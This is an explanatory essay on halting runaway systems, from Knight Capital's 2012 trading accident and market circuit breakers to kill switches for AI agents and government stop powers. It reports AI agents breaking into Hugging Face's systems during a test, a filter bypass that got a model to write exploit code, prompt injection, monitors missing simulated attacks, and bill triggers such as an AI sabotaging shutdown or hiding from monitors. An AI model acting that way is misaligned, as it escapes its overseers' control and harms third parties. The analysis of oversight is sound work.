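Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. In late July 2012 the firm began installing new code on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and no second technician checked the work.

That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders carrying that flag reached the eighth server on 1 August, the server sent out smaller orders continuously, however many shares it had already bought or sold.

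From about 8:01 am, an internal system sent a group of Knight employees 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The fault could do no damage until the market opened at 9:30, so the firm had almost an hour and a half to find it.

Over the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones. These led to more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares of 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

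Dividing the loss by the stopping delay gives the average rate of harm:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

At that rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, and a halt after one minute to about $10 million. These estimates are rough because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions, and because the rate of trading probably rose during the episode. Technicians trying to fix the fault removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and more customer orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers too.

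Knight's senior staff noticed the problem early in the 45 minutes, when they saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts at the market open. But the account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these had come from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The SEC also found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally or for guiding staff through a serious incident. Technicians looked for the cause while the router stayed connected. Most of the delay therefore seems to have been spent deciding what to do and finding a control that worked.

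An automatic limit could have avoided that delay. The account had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an enforced limit would have taken effect within the first second. One of Knight's trading groups already used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies that exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

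Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed the system involved but did not check broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

A market-wide breaker would have helped little, because it is triggered by a fall in the whole index and Knight was buying some stocks while selling others. In 37 stocks the price moved more than 10%, with Knight accounting for over half the trading. Other traders could see that something was wrong, but they had no way to disconnect Knight's router. The SEC (2013) later announced that the firm had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement case under the market access rule.

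### How market halts have performed

The best-known successful halt came during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell steeply within minutes. At 2:45:28 pm, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds in its main S&P 500 futures contract, an agreement to buy or sell the value of the index at a later date. The SEC and the US futures regulator later found that selling pressure eased and buyers returned during the pause. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

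Many individual stocks and funds kept falling after the futures had begun to recover, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The market-wide breaker of the time required a 10% fall, so it never triggered. One episode is not enough to show that the five-second pause caused the recovery, since the selling might have run out anyway. But it suggests that a very short halt may be enough when the trouble is a temporary shortage of buyers, because trading programs can recalculate and return within seconds.

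Halts on single stocks did worse on 24 August 2015. The S&P 500 fell about 5% soon after the opening, too little for a market-wide halt. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds that day, about 30 times the daily average for 2025. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of stocks and trade like a single stock. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They could not do this reliably when the fund or some of its stocks were not trading. Some funds paused, reopened and paused again. The exchanges later rewrote their reopening procedures.

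China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days in January 2016. A 5% fall in the country's main index of large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index passed both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January. On 7 January, trading resumed for only a minute or two after the first halt before the 7% limit closed the market, within half an hour of opening. The regulator withdrew the breaker from 8 January. The thresholds were two percentage points apart, which gave investors very little room to trade between the first halt and the closure. The gap is six points in the United States and seven in South Korea.

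In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Each time, trading stopped for 15 minutes and resumed in an orderly way. On three of the four days the index closed lower than when the halt began, and on the 16th it closed down 12%, close to the second threshold. An industry working group judged that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though its members included exchanges and trading firms, which were partly assessing their own arrangements.

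On 16 March, the day of the third halt, the New York Stock Exchange was also proposing new rules for restarting the market after a 20% fall, according to an SEC notice (2020). Two years later, the SEC made the whole circuit breaker permanent in its *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022).

### South Korea's halts in 2026

South Korea's sidecar is an unusual trading halt because it stops only program trading. When futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of the main market's largest stocks, rise or fall at least 5% for a minute, the exchange suspends program-trading orders in the same direction for five minutes. Individual investors and everyone in the futures market can keep trading (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*).

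Sidecars used to be rare. DigitalToday (2026) counted three in 2025. Im counted 49 on the main market in 2026 by late September, compared with 26 during the financial crisis of 2008. On 28 and 29 July 2026, a sidecar stopped program selling early in the day, but prices kept falling until the full circuit breaker halted all trading.

The full breaker also became common, with seven of its 13 KOSPI halts since 2000 coming in 2026, FnNews (2026) reported in mid-July. The year's tenth halt came on 6 November, when trading stopped at 9:03 am after the index fell more than 8%, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

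These numbers could mean the halts were failing, or only that the market had become much more volatile. Five of the seven halts before mid-July came after new leveraged funds tied to two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, began trading in late May. These funds multiply a stock's daily gains and losses, so they must buy after it rises and sell after it falls. On peak days their turnover was around 40% of the KOSPI total, according to AMRO, a regional economic research organisation. AMRO thinks the funds' effect on volatility depends on whether other investors trade in the opposite direction. Lee also quotes the economist Shin Se-don, who saw the July fall as an inevitable correction of an overheated market.

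The July sidecars are consistent with either reading, but they show that halting the programs is not enough when people also want to sell. Stopping a software agent works better when only the agent is doing harm, as in Yue's inbox.

### The magnet effect

Everyone in a market knows the thresholds that trigger a halt, and this may defeat the thresholds' purpose. As prices near a threshold, investors who fear being unable to sell during the halt may hurry to sell before it, which pushes prices closer to the threshold.

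The logic resembles the earlier calculation for pressing a stop button. Let q be the chance of a halt before an investor has finished selling, L the loss from being stuck, and s the extra cost of selling in a hurry. Rushing pays, on average, when

q × L > s, which is the same as q > s / L.

If being stuck in a halt would cost investors 2% of their investment and rushing to sell would cost 0.2%, they should rush once the chance of a halt exceeds one in ten. Their sales lower the price and raise the chance of a halt for everyone who has not yet sold, so some of those investors rush too.

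*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, presents a fuller model with a stock, a bond and two investors who disagree about the stock's prospects. The more optimistic investor borrows to buy extra shares. This debt is tolerable while the market is open, because the optimist can sell if the price drops. Nobody can sell during a halt, and a large enough fall could leave the optimist unable to repay. The optimist must therefore cut the debt before the halt by selling shares to the pessimist, who will buy them only at a lower price. The breaker thus makes its own threshold easier to reach, even though neither investor panics or makes a mistake.

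According to Kim's (2025) slides summarising the paper, the breaker also lowers the share price and increases volatility, which climbs faster as the threshold approaches. Investors are worse off overall, especially the more risk-averse, although the breaker can help when many traders are irrational speculators. The researchers tested the model on S&P 500 futures from April 2013 to December 2020 and found its main predictions in the data.

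Evidence from other markets is mixed. In Taiwan, where a stock's price could move only a set percentage in a day, David Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices clearly sped up as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak signs of this near the lower one. Fear of being trapped in a crash does not easily explain that difference. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) did not find the effect in Spain, where reaching a limit starts an auction of a few minutes. A short auction may give investors little reason to rush, because they can soon trade again at a price that reflects everyone's orders.

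The fall in Chinese share prices in January 2016 looks like a magnet effect, since prices fell from the first threshold to the second within minutes of trading reopening. Critics of the Korean sidecar say that investors there also hurry to place orders before the suspension. But a price that reaches a threshold has usually been moving fast already. To isolate the effect, a researcher would have to compare falls of the same size and speed with and without a threshold nearby, and crashes are too rare to provide many close matches.

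The design of a trading halt may reduce the incentive to rush to sell before it triggers. Lee describes a rule in Hong Kong under which, when a large stock's price moves too far within five minutes, trading continues for the next five minutes within a fixed price band. Sellers can still sell if someone will pay a price within the band, so they have less reason to fear the trigger. The United States dropped its own sidecar in 1999, after the SEC found that trading halts could interfere with how prices are set.

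A preset limit on a software agent would have this side effect only if someone, or the agent itself, could gain by acting before the halt. A wiki bot with a simple fault does not speed up as it nears an edit limit, but a language-model agent told to finish a job under an hourly spending cap might do its most expensive work first. Its operator could test for that.

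## Kill switches for AI agents held by authorised staff

Commercial products that stop a company's AI agents give control to the company's own staff, much as a trading firm controls the kill switch for its own programs. A customer-service agent has no share price that could trip a circuit breaker, so stopping it usually depends on someone who can recognise the fault and has the authority to act.

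### Why companies keep the button to themselves

An AI agent acts on authority that its operator gave it, and the law has long let whoever grants such authority revoke it. Bystanders can't revoke it on this basis because they didn't grant it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes handling AI agents through private contracts, starts from the common-law rule that a principal, the person an agent acts for, ends the relationship by revoking the agent's authority. The proposal would extend this rule down the chain of delegation, so that cancelling one agent's credentials also cancels those of every sub-agent it had passed work to.

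Staff should also know what the agent is meant to be doing. A sudden burst of refunds could be a fault or the planned response to a product recall, and a customer can't tell which. Observers misread Addbot's deletions on Wikipedia in the same way, even though its task was public, and companies usually don't publish their agents' instructions.

Stopping an AI system can also break work in progress. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, says in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* that taking a system offline in the middle of payments or fraud screening, with nothing to replace it, is itself an operational incident for a bank. He would have staff slow the system first, then restrict what it can do, then require human approval, and stop it completely only if that fails. Choosing among those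 steps takes knowledge of the system, and Perez likewise says a process that must shut down in sequence needs trained operators.

Banks need a fallback no matter who holds the stop button. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a developer might have to cut off access to its model, which would disrupt the daily work of companies that rely on it.

The last reason is security. Fraudsters would want to press a public stop button on a shop's fraud-screening agent, and a competitor might press one on the shop's customer-service agent during the busiest week of the year. Limiting the control to a few staff accounts keeps most of these people out, though someone could still impersonate an authorised person.

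The weakest part of this case is the assumption that staff know which agents are running. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 68% of organisations were highly confident in their view of their AI agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Only 19% were highly confident that they fully retire agents they no longer use. Token Security, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for tracking such software and benefits from alarming answers. Still, staff can't stop an agent they don't know about, and Knight Capital's losses came from a function the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

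### How current products stop an agent

An agent needs credentials to act on a company's systems. These are often access tokens, which are digital passes that expire after a set time. The agent's program then requests new ones. Staff can disable the agent's identity so that it gets no new tokens, and they can revoke the tokens it already holds.

Okta, which sells login and identity services, uses the term "kill switch" for a manual procedure. An administrator disables the agent's record, then the application linked to it, then the authorisation server, which issues the tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but those it already has keep working until they expire or the administrator revokes them. The procedure doesn't start automatically when the agent behaves oddly. Okta plans to add automatic triggers. Meanwhile, it advises customers who need a near-immediate response to set up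 monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure for staff to follow.

In an emergency, tokens that remain valid after the procedure matter more than the number of steps. As an invented example, suppose an agent is sending 10 wrong emails a minute and its tokens last an hour. The administrator needs five minutes to see the alert and sign in, then a minute for each of the three steps, so the agent sends 80 wrong emails before the procedure ends. If it renewed its token just before the last step, it can send another 600 afterwards. Spending one more minute revoking tokens would prevent nearly all of those. Revoking them first would achieve little, because the agent could request replacements straight away. An administrator who has never rehearsed the procedure could easily get the order wrong or assume that the third step had stopped the agent.

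Other products put a checkpoint, or gateway, between the agent and its tools. The gateway can refuse the agent's tool calls, such as requests to make payments or delete files, whatever the model outputs. The switch may depend on a network connection that can fail, so TechTarget suggests that an agent that loses contact with its switch should lock itself or drop to a limited mode.

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a gateway control called Agent Kill Switch. Staff can use it to stop one request, one session, one instance (a running copy of an agent) or everything in a company's account. When they quarantine an instance, every relay that passes its prompts to a language model blocks its traffic, and neighbouring agents reject its requests. The product records who intervened, when, and what the stop affected.

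MuleSoft also claims that staff can return an agent to the exact state it was in before the stop, so that a mistaken stop delays the agent by only seconds. If that is true, a mistaken stop would often do as little harm as it does on a wiki. The feature is less suited to justified stops. One of MuleSoft's reasons for stopping an agent is prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker causes the agent to disregard its instructions. Restoring the exact earlier state could also restore the attacker's text.

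In early September 2026, an executive at the security company CrowdStrike told SiliconANGLE that it had no kill switch for a rogue agent, at least in the form customers might expect. CrowdStrike (2026) announced one in November. The switch cuts off access to chosen AI models and their providers at a gateway, which leaves an agent's program with no model to decide its next step. Agents that are working properly would also stop if they use the same model through that gateway. CrowdStrike lists the ability to stop agents by type as "coming soon", and EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that controls over devices, cloud systems and identities were also unfinished.

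| Method | What it stops | What staff may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the agent's identity | New tokens | Old tokens work until they expire |
| Revoke existing tokens | Access through those tokens | The program can request more if its identity still works |
| Block tool calls at a gateway | Actions that pass through the gateway | Routes that bypass it |
| Quarantine one instance | One running copy | Other copies with the same fault |
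| Cut off a model | All agents that reach the model through the gateway | Healthy agents stop too |
| Stop the whole fleet | All the company's agents on that platform | Someone has to take over their work |

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the procedure OpenAI adopted afterwards, an AI monitor alerts staff to apparently dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Staff who can't decide must therefore pause the activity, whereas at Knight Capital indecision left the router running. Half an hour is still a long time for a fast agent. At Knight's average rate of loss, 30 minutes would have cost about $306 million. OpenAI says it wants fully automatic shutdowns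 for severe cases.

A procedure that starts with an alert also depends on the monitoring to detect the problem. Anthropic, another AI developer, tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reported that half of the attacks escaped detection in every trial, and that the monitoring caught only eight of the 40 in every trial.

### What developers disclose about stop controls

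*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public survey of deployed agents. It documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, from chat assistants that can use tools to platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The researchers found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30. They found none for Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx or n8n, although all four run autonomously.

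Some of the stops that did exist were crude. On certain business platforms, staff could only stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. A company with thirteen agents would have to halt all of them to stop a faulty one, which makes a mistaken stop more disruptive and gives staff a reason to hesitate. Users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, could not easily intervene while the agent was carrying out a task.

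The index is better known for finding that 135 of its 240 entries on safety (eight for each agent) had no public information. These entries cover matters such as safety tests and guardrails. The researchers recorded emergency stops in a separate category, so the figure is weak evidence of how many agents can be stopped. The missing information does limit what outsiders can learn about an agent before they rely on it.

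Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test the agents, so some documented stops may not work, and some agents may have stops that their developers never described. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index also predates the announcements by OpenAI and CrowdStrike, and this market can change a lot in ten months.

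### How quickly companies could stop an agent

Most evidence on companies' readiness comes from surveys of their staff. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 of them worldwide. Asked how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% said within an hour and 7% said longer. About four in five of those who gave an estimate chose an hour or less, but Knight's entire episode lasted less than an hour. In the European results, 59% did not know and 21% said they could do it within half an hour.

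Regular testing looks rarer still. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tests it regularly. Another 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026).

Some respondents who answered "don't know" may work for organisations that can stop their AI systems, since an auditor may be unaware of a procedure that the operations team practises every month. ISACA also asked about AI systems in general, and it has some interest in finding a gap because it offers AI training and credentials. But its respondents work in security, audit and governance, and some of them would have to call for a stop or check that one is possible. If they don't know how long a stop takes,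 finding out will add to the delay.

Bankers gave a similar impression. Wolters Kluwer, an information company, asked 230 of them where their bank was least prepared for AI risk, and 34% chose kill-switch protocols, American Banker reports. The article's headline figure of 72% combines them with the 38% who chose reporting AI failures to regulators. Neither figure shows how many banks lack a kill switch, because a banker could choose kill-switch protocols as the weakest area even if their bank had a decent kill switch.

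In a survey described in TechInformed's *A CISO's guide to the AI agents containment gap*, six in ten organisations could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent, and 55% could not isolate an AI system from the wider network. Between 56% and 59% had adopted measures for watching their agents, but only 37% to 40% had measures for containing them. Salt Security, a vendor, found that 17.5% could interrupt agents automatically, according to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026). The two findings are compatible, since staff may be able to stop an agent by hand where no automatic system does. None of these surveys timed an actual stop. A company could time one in an afternoon with a harmless test agent. TechTarget recommends such drills, including a check that the agent's credentials no longer work.

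Companies do withdraw agents that cause problems. Sinch, which sells communications software, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% of the enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch, most often because it exposed customer data. The share was 81% among those with the most mature governance, perhaps because they were better at noticing problems. The figures don't show how long the agents had been exposing data before they were stopped, and a rollback decided over several weeks is very different from an emergency stop.

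### Letting the whole team press

Some advocates of wider access accept that outsiders should not have a stop button, but object to giving one only to a few administrators. *Distributed Kill Switch*, an online guide for companies, proposes letting everyone on a team that works with an agent halt it. The stop takes effect at once, without a support ticket, and the person who pressed the button can explain later. The company logs and reviews each halt but does not punish it by default, because people who expect punishment will stop using the button. The guide suggests, as one way to do this, a stop signal that every agent checks before each step, much like a wiki bot's shutoff page but internal to the company.

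The guide also calls this a "one-vote veto". Its only named example is Luyan Industries, a Chinese manufacturer of car electronics, where any employee can reportedly stop a project or an agent's workflow. The evidence is very weak, because the story comes from a webinar with no stable public recording, and *Scaling Agentic AI*, a set of notes on it, relies on an automatic transcript. The guide says that nobody has independently confirmed the results. US offshore drilling rules are an older and stronger precedent, since they give everyone on a platform the authority to stop dangerous work.

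The main advantage of letting more people stop an agent is speed. The administrator may be asleep or in a meeting when a colleague who handles the agent's output sees the error happen. Suppose each person on a team has a 20% chance of noticing a fault in its first ten minutes, independently of the others. With eight people, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%, and with sixteen it is 97%. If each person also makes one mistaken stop a year, doubling the team from eight to sixteen adds 14 percentage points of detection and raises the number of false stops from eight a year to sixteen. The gain in detection is smaller if everybody watches the same dashboard, because they will tend to miss the same things.

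Whether eight false stops a year are tolerable depends on what each one halts. *Distributed Kill Switch* therefore limits who may use a stop according to how much it halts. Anyone on the team may block a single email or end one run of the agent. Fewer people may pause a workflow across the company, and only a senior council may end the whole programme. The scheme requires a product that can stop a single instance, which some of the platforms in the AI Agent Index could not do.

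The guide concedes several problems. People without training may press the button too often, or may not realise they are allowed to press it. If every halt sets off the company's most serious incident procedure, colleagues will soon resent whoever pressed the button. By the time somebody stops one agent, another may already have acted on its output.

### What a staff-only switch leaves to outsiders

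Even if every employee can press the stop button, the people the agent harms may not work for the operator. A flawless switch held by the operator would not have helped Shambaugh during the six days the operator left the agent running.

Defenders of staff control can reply that outsiders may report the harm to staff, who will stop the agent if the report is sound. This lets staff screen out pranks and leaves the decision to people who know what a halt would break. It works well when the harmed person knows whom to contact, someone reads the message promptly, and the harm develops slowly enough for staff to act in time.

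Outsiders often don't know whom to contact. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Only seven published stable technical identifiers that a website could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests cryptographically, which let sites verify where they came from. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion with its own defences without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own four days later. Hugging Face therefore could not have asked OpenAI to use a kill switch during the intrusion.

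When one company hires another, complaints can also fail to reach the staff who hold the switch. Elaine Duffus, a compliance specialist at Wolters Kluwer, asked whether a collections agency hired by a bank must tell the bank when customers complain about messages from the agency's AI. If it doesn't have to, the bank's staff could have a working switch and never learn that they should use it.

A report that reaches the right desk still leaves the decision to a company that pays for the halt and may not pay for the harm. Let s be the share of the harm that falls on the company, through compensation, fines or lost customers. A company that counts only its own costs will stop the agent when

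p > C / (C + s × H).

If the harm from a fault is nine times the cost of a false stop and the company bears all of that harm, staff should press the switch once the chance of a fault exceeds 10%. If the company bears a third of the harm, they will wait until the chance is above 25%, and if it bears a ninth, until it is above 50%. Better monitoring or a faster switch won't change those thresholds. Making the company liable for more of the harm would lower them, as would giving someone outside the company part of the decision.

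## Stops ordered by public authorities

Governments already halt dangerous products. US officials grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. An authority could similarly order a company to stop an AI agent that it would rather keep running. In June 2026 the US government used export rules against two of Anthropic's models, and customers everywhere lost access within hours. Few laws are written for stopping AI systems, and several of those leave the decision to the companies.

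### The case for a public power to halt

An operator earns money while its agent runs and may bear only a fraction of the harm, so it tends to stop the agent too late. An official who counts the whole harm would order the stop sooner. Many of the people harmed, like Shambaugh, have no contract with the operator that they could use to require an earlier stop.

An authority can also order several companies to act at once when each controls only part of a system. Voluntary cooperation is fragile. Perez describes how security companies and internet registries worked together against the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008. One participant recalled that the group couldn't force anyone to do anything, because people would quit.

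Some systems may have no reliable stop unless a law requires one. According to a statement of support for the AI Kill Switch Act published by Congressman Ted Lieu's office, no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

### The case against it

Officials usually hear about a fault after the operator does. California gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute doesn't say what the receiving office should do with the report. An agent that sends wrong bills will have sent them all by the time officials hear of the fault. A public order to stop is more useful against harm that continues for days, or against a model that many people could misuse.

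Officials can also be too quick to order a stop, because they don't pay for it. Let t be the share of the halt's cost that an official takes into account. An official who counts all of the harm will order a stop when

p > t × C / (t × C + H).

If a missed stop does nine times as much harm as a false one, a stop is justified when the chance that it is needed is above 10%. An official who counts only a third of the harm done by a halt will order one when that chance is above about 3.6%, and so will order many stops that do more harm than good. A government that sees AI as a race against another country might make the opposite mistake and wait too long.

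Officials could also use the power to order stops for political ends, such as halting a critic's product while leaving a similar one from a friendlier company alone. An order against a model reaches much further than an order against one agent, because thousands of operators may have built agents on it.

### What the law provides now

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. The button is for the person assigned to oversee the system by the deployer, the organisation using it. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. It must then inform the provider and the authorities. Perez notes that the provider writes those instructions and that no public authority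 may press the button.

Neither duty applies yet. An amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley says entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules days before they were due to start. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The first date covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. These include recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that tidies an inbox or writes blog posts would probably not count as high-risk, so even if the two articles had been in force, they would not have helped Yue or Shambaugh.

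EU authorities' powers mostly concern whether a product may stay on the market. National authorities can give a firm up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and a recall can include disabling systems already in use. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

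South Korea comes closer to a public stop button. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the law spreads the power across the whole government and doesn't set up a body to use it. The law also lets the science minister recommend, but not require, that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a function it never built. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, provides funding for research into how such a shutdown might work.

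Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authority, which can also itself order a suspension or recall. For systems already running when the law took effect, the authority may act before an incident if it determines that they risk causing serious harm. That power lasts 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance.

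Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found a binding stop requirement in only seven: the EU Act, a Vietnamese law, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, and a California law that requires AI providers to revoke the licence of a customer who disables the provider's labelling of AI-made content. Only the EU Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four suspend a service or end someone's right to use it. None of the forty specifies who may restart a halted system or on what evidence, which the offshore drilling rules do in a sentence or two.

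The ratio of seven to forty depends on what is counted. The forty include thirteen similar US state laws on companion chatbots, and twelve international texts, technical standards and company policies, most of which could not bind anyone. If the chatbot laws are counted as one and those twelve are left out, the ratio becomes seven to sixteen. The gaps in the seven support Perez's argument better than the ratio does.

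### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government had no law for halting AI systems, so it relied on export controls in June 2026. Anthropic had given Mythos 5, a model skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of cyber-defenders. Fable 5, the version for the general public, was the same model with filters that blocked dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way past the filters and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them.

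| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon shares its findings with the administration |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
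| 26 June | Commerce clears Mythos 5 for a list of organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports the 90-minute deadline. Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily within 24 hours and that the company refused. On either account, the order took effect quickly for a government measure, but almost five hours passed between the letter and the loss of access, about six times as long as Knight Capital's entire accident.

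The letter barred foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not order a shutdown, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an operator whose agent used Fable 5 could switch to one of those.

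The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, with which it privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for an export. Just Security notes that the department had regularly used such letters to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a few countries, including Russia and China, yet it restricted all foreign nationals. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

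Whether using a model counts as an export is unsettled. A user receives answers but never the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and held that potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that it covered remote use. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

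The public evidence suggests that this was a false stop, though much of it comes from Anthropic. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. In the earlier inequality, H should include only the harm that a halt would prevent.

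David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the danger as far more serious and the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused to act. S&P Global reports that Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks. The government has not published a specific finding that outsiders could check against Anthropic's tests, and its letter to the company gave no details of the security concern.

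The episode also illustrates the worry that stop orders could be used for political ends. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. That could be true, but no published standard defined the bar.

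Access returned in stages. According to Tech Policy Press, the first clearance covered listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about misuse. Perez considers this staged return, tied to evidence of a repair, a good practice that existing stop rules barely cover.

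Some critics of the order still want the government to have such a power. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that there had been no real bypass, but thinks the White House must be able to take a model offline for a good reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also accepts a power to block unsafe deployments, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

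### The AI Kill Switch Act and other proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a statutory process the following month. They cited the June order when announcing the bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The 13 July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which was introduced on 23 July, covers companies that offer AI systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop.

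These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify compliance, for instance by inspection.

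The Secretary could act only after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful shutdown.
- It did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- It hid what it was doing from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A bypassed filter is not on the list, so the bill would probably not have authorised the June order. The fourth item sets no minimum harm and could be read to include an agent that deletes one person's emails. The list also excludes incidents during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke into Hugging Face, and lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion applies to an agent that has escaped from a test.

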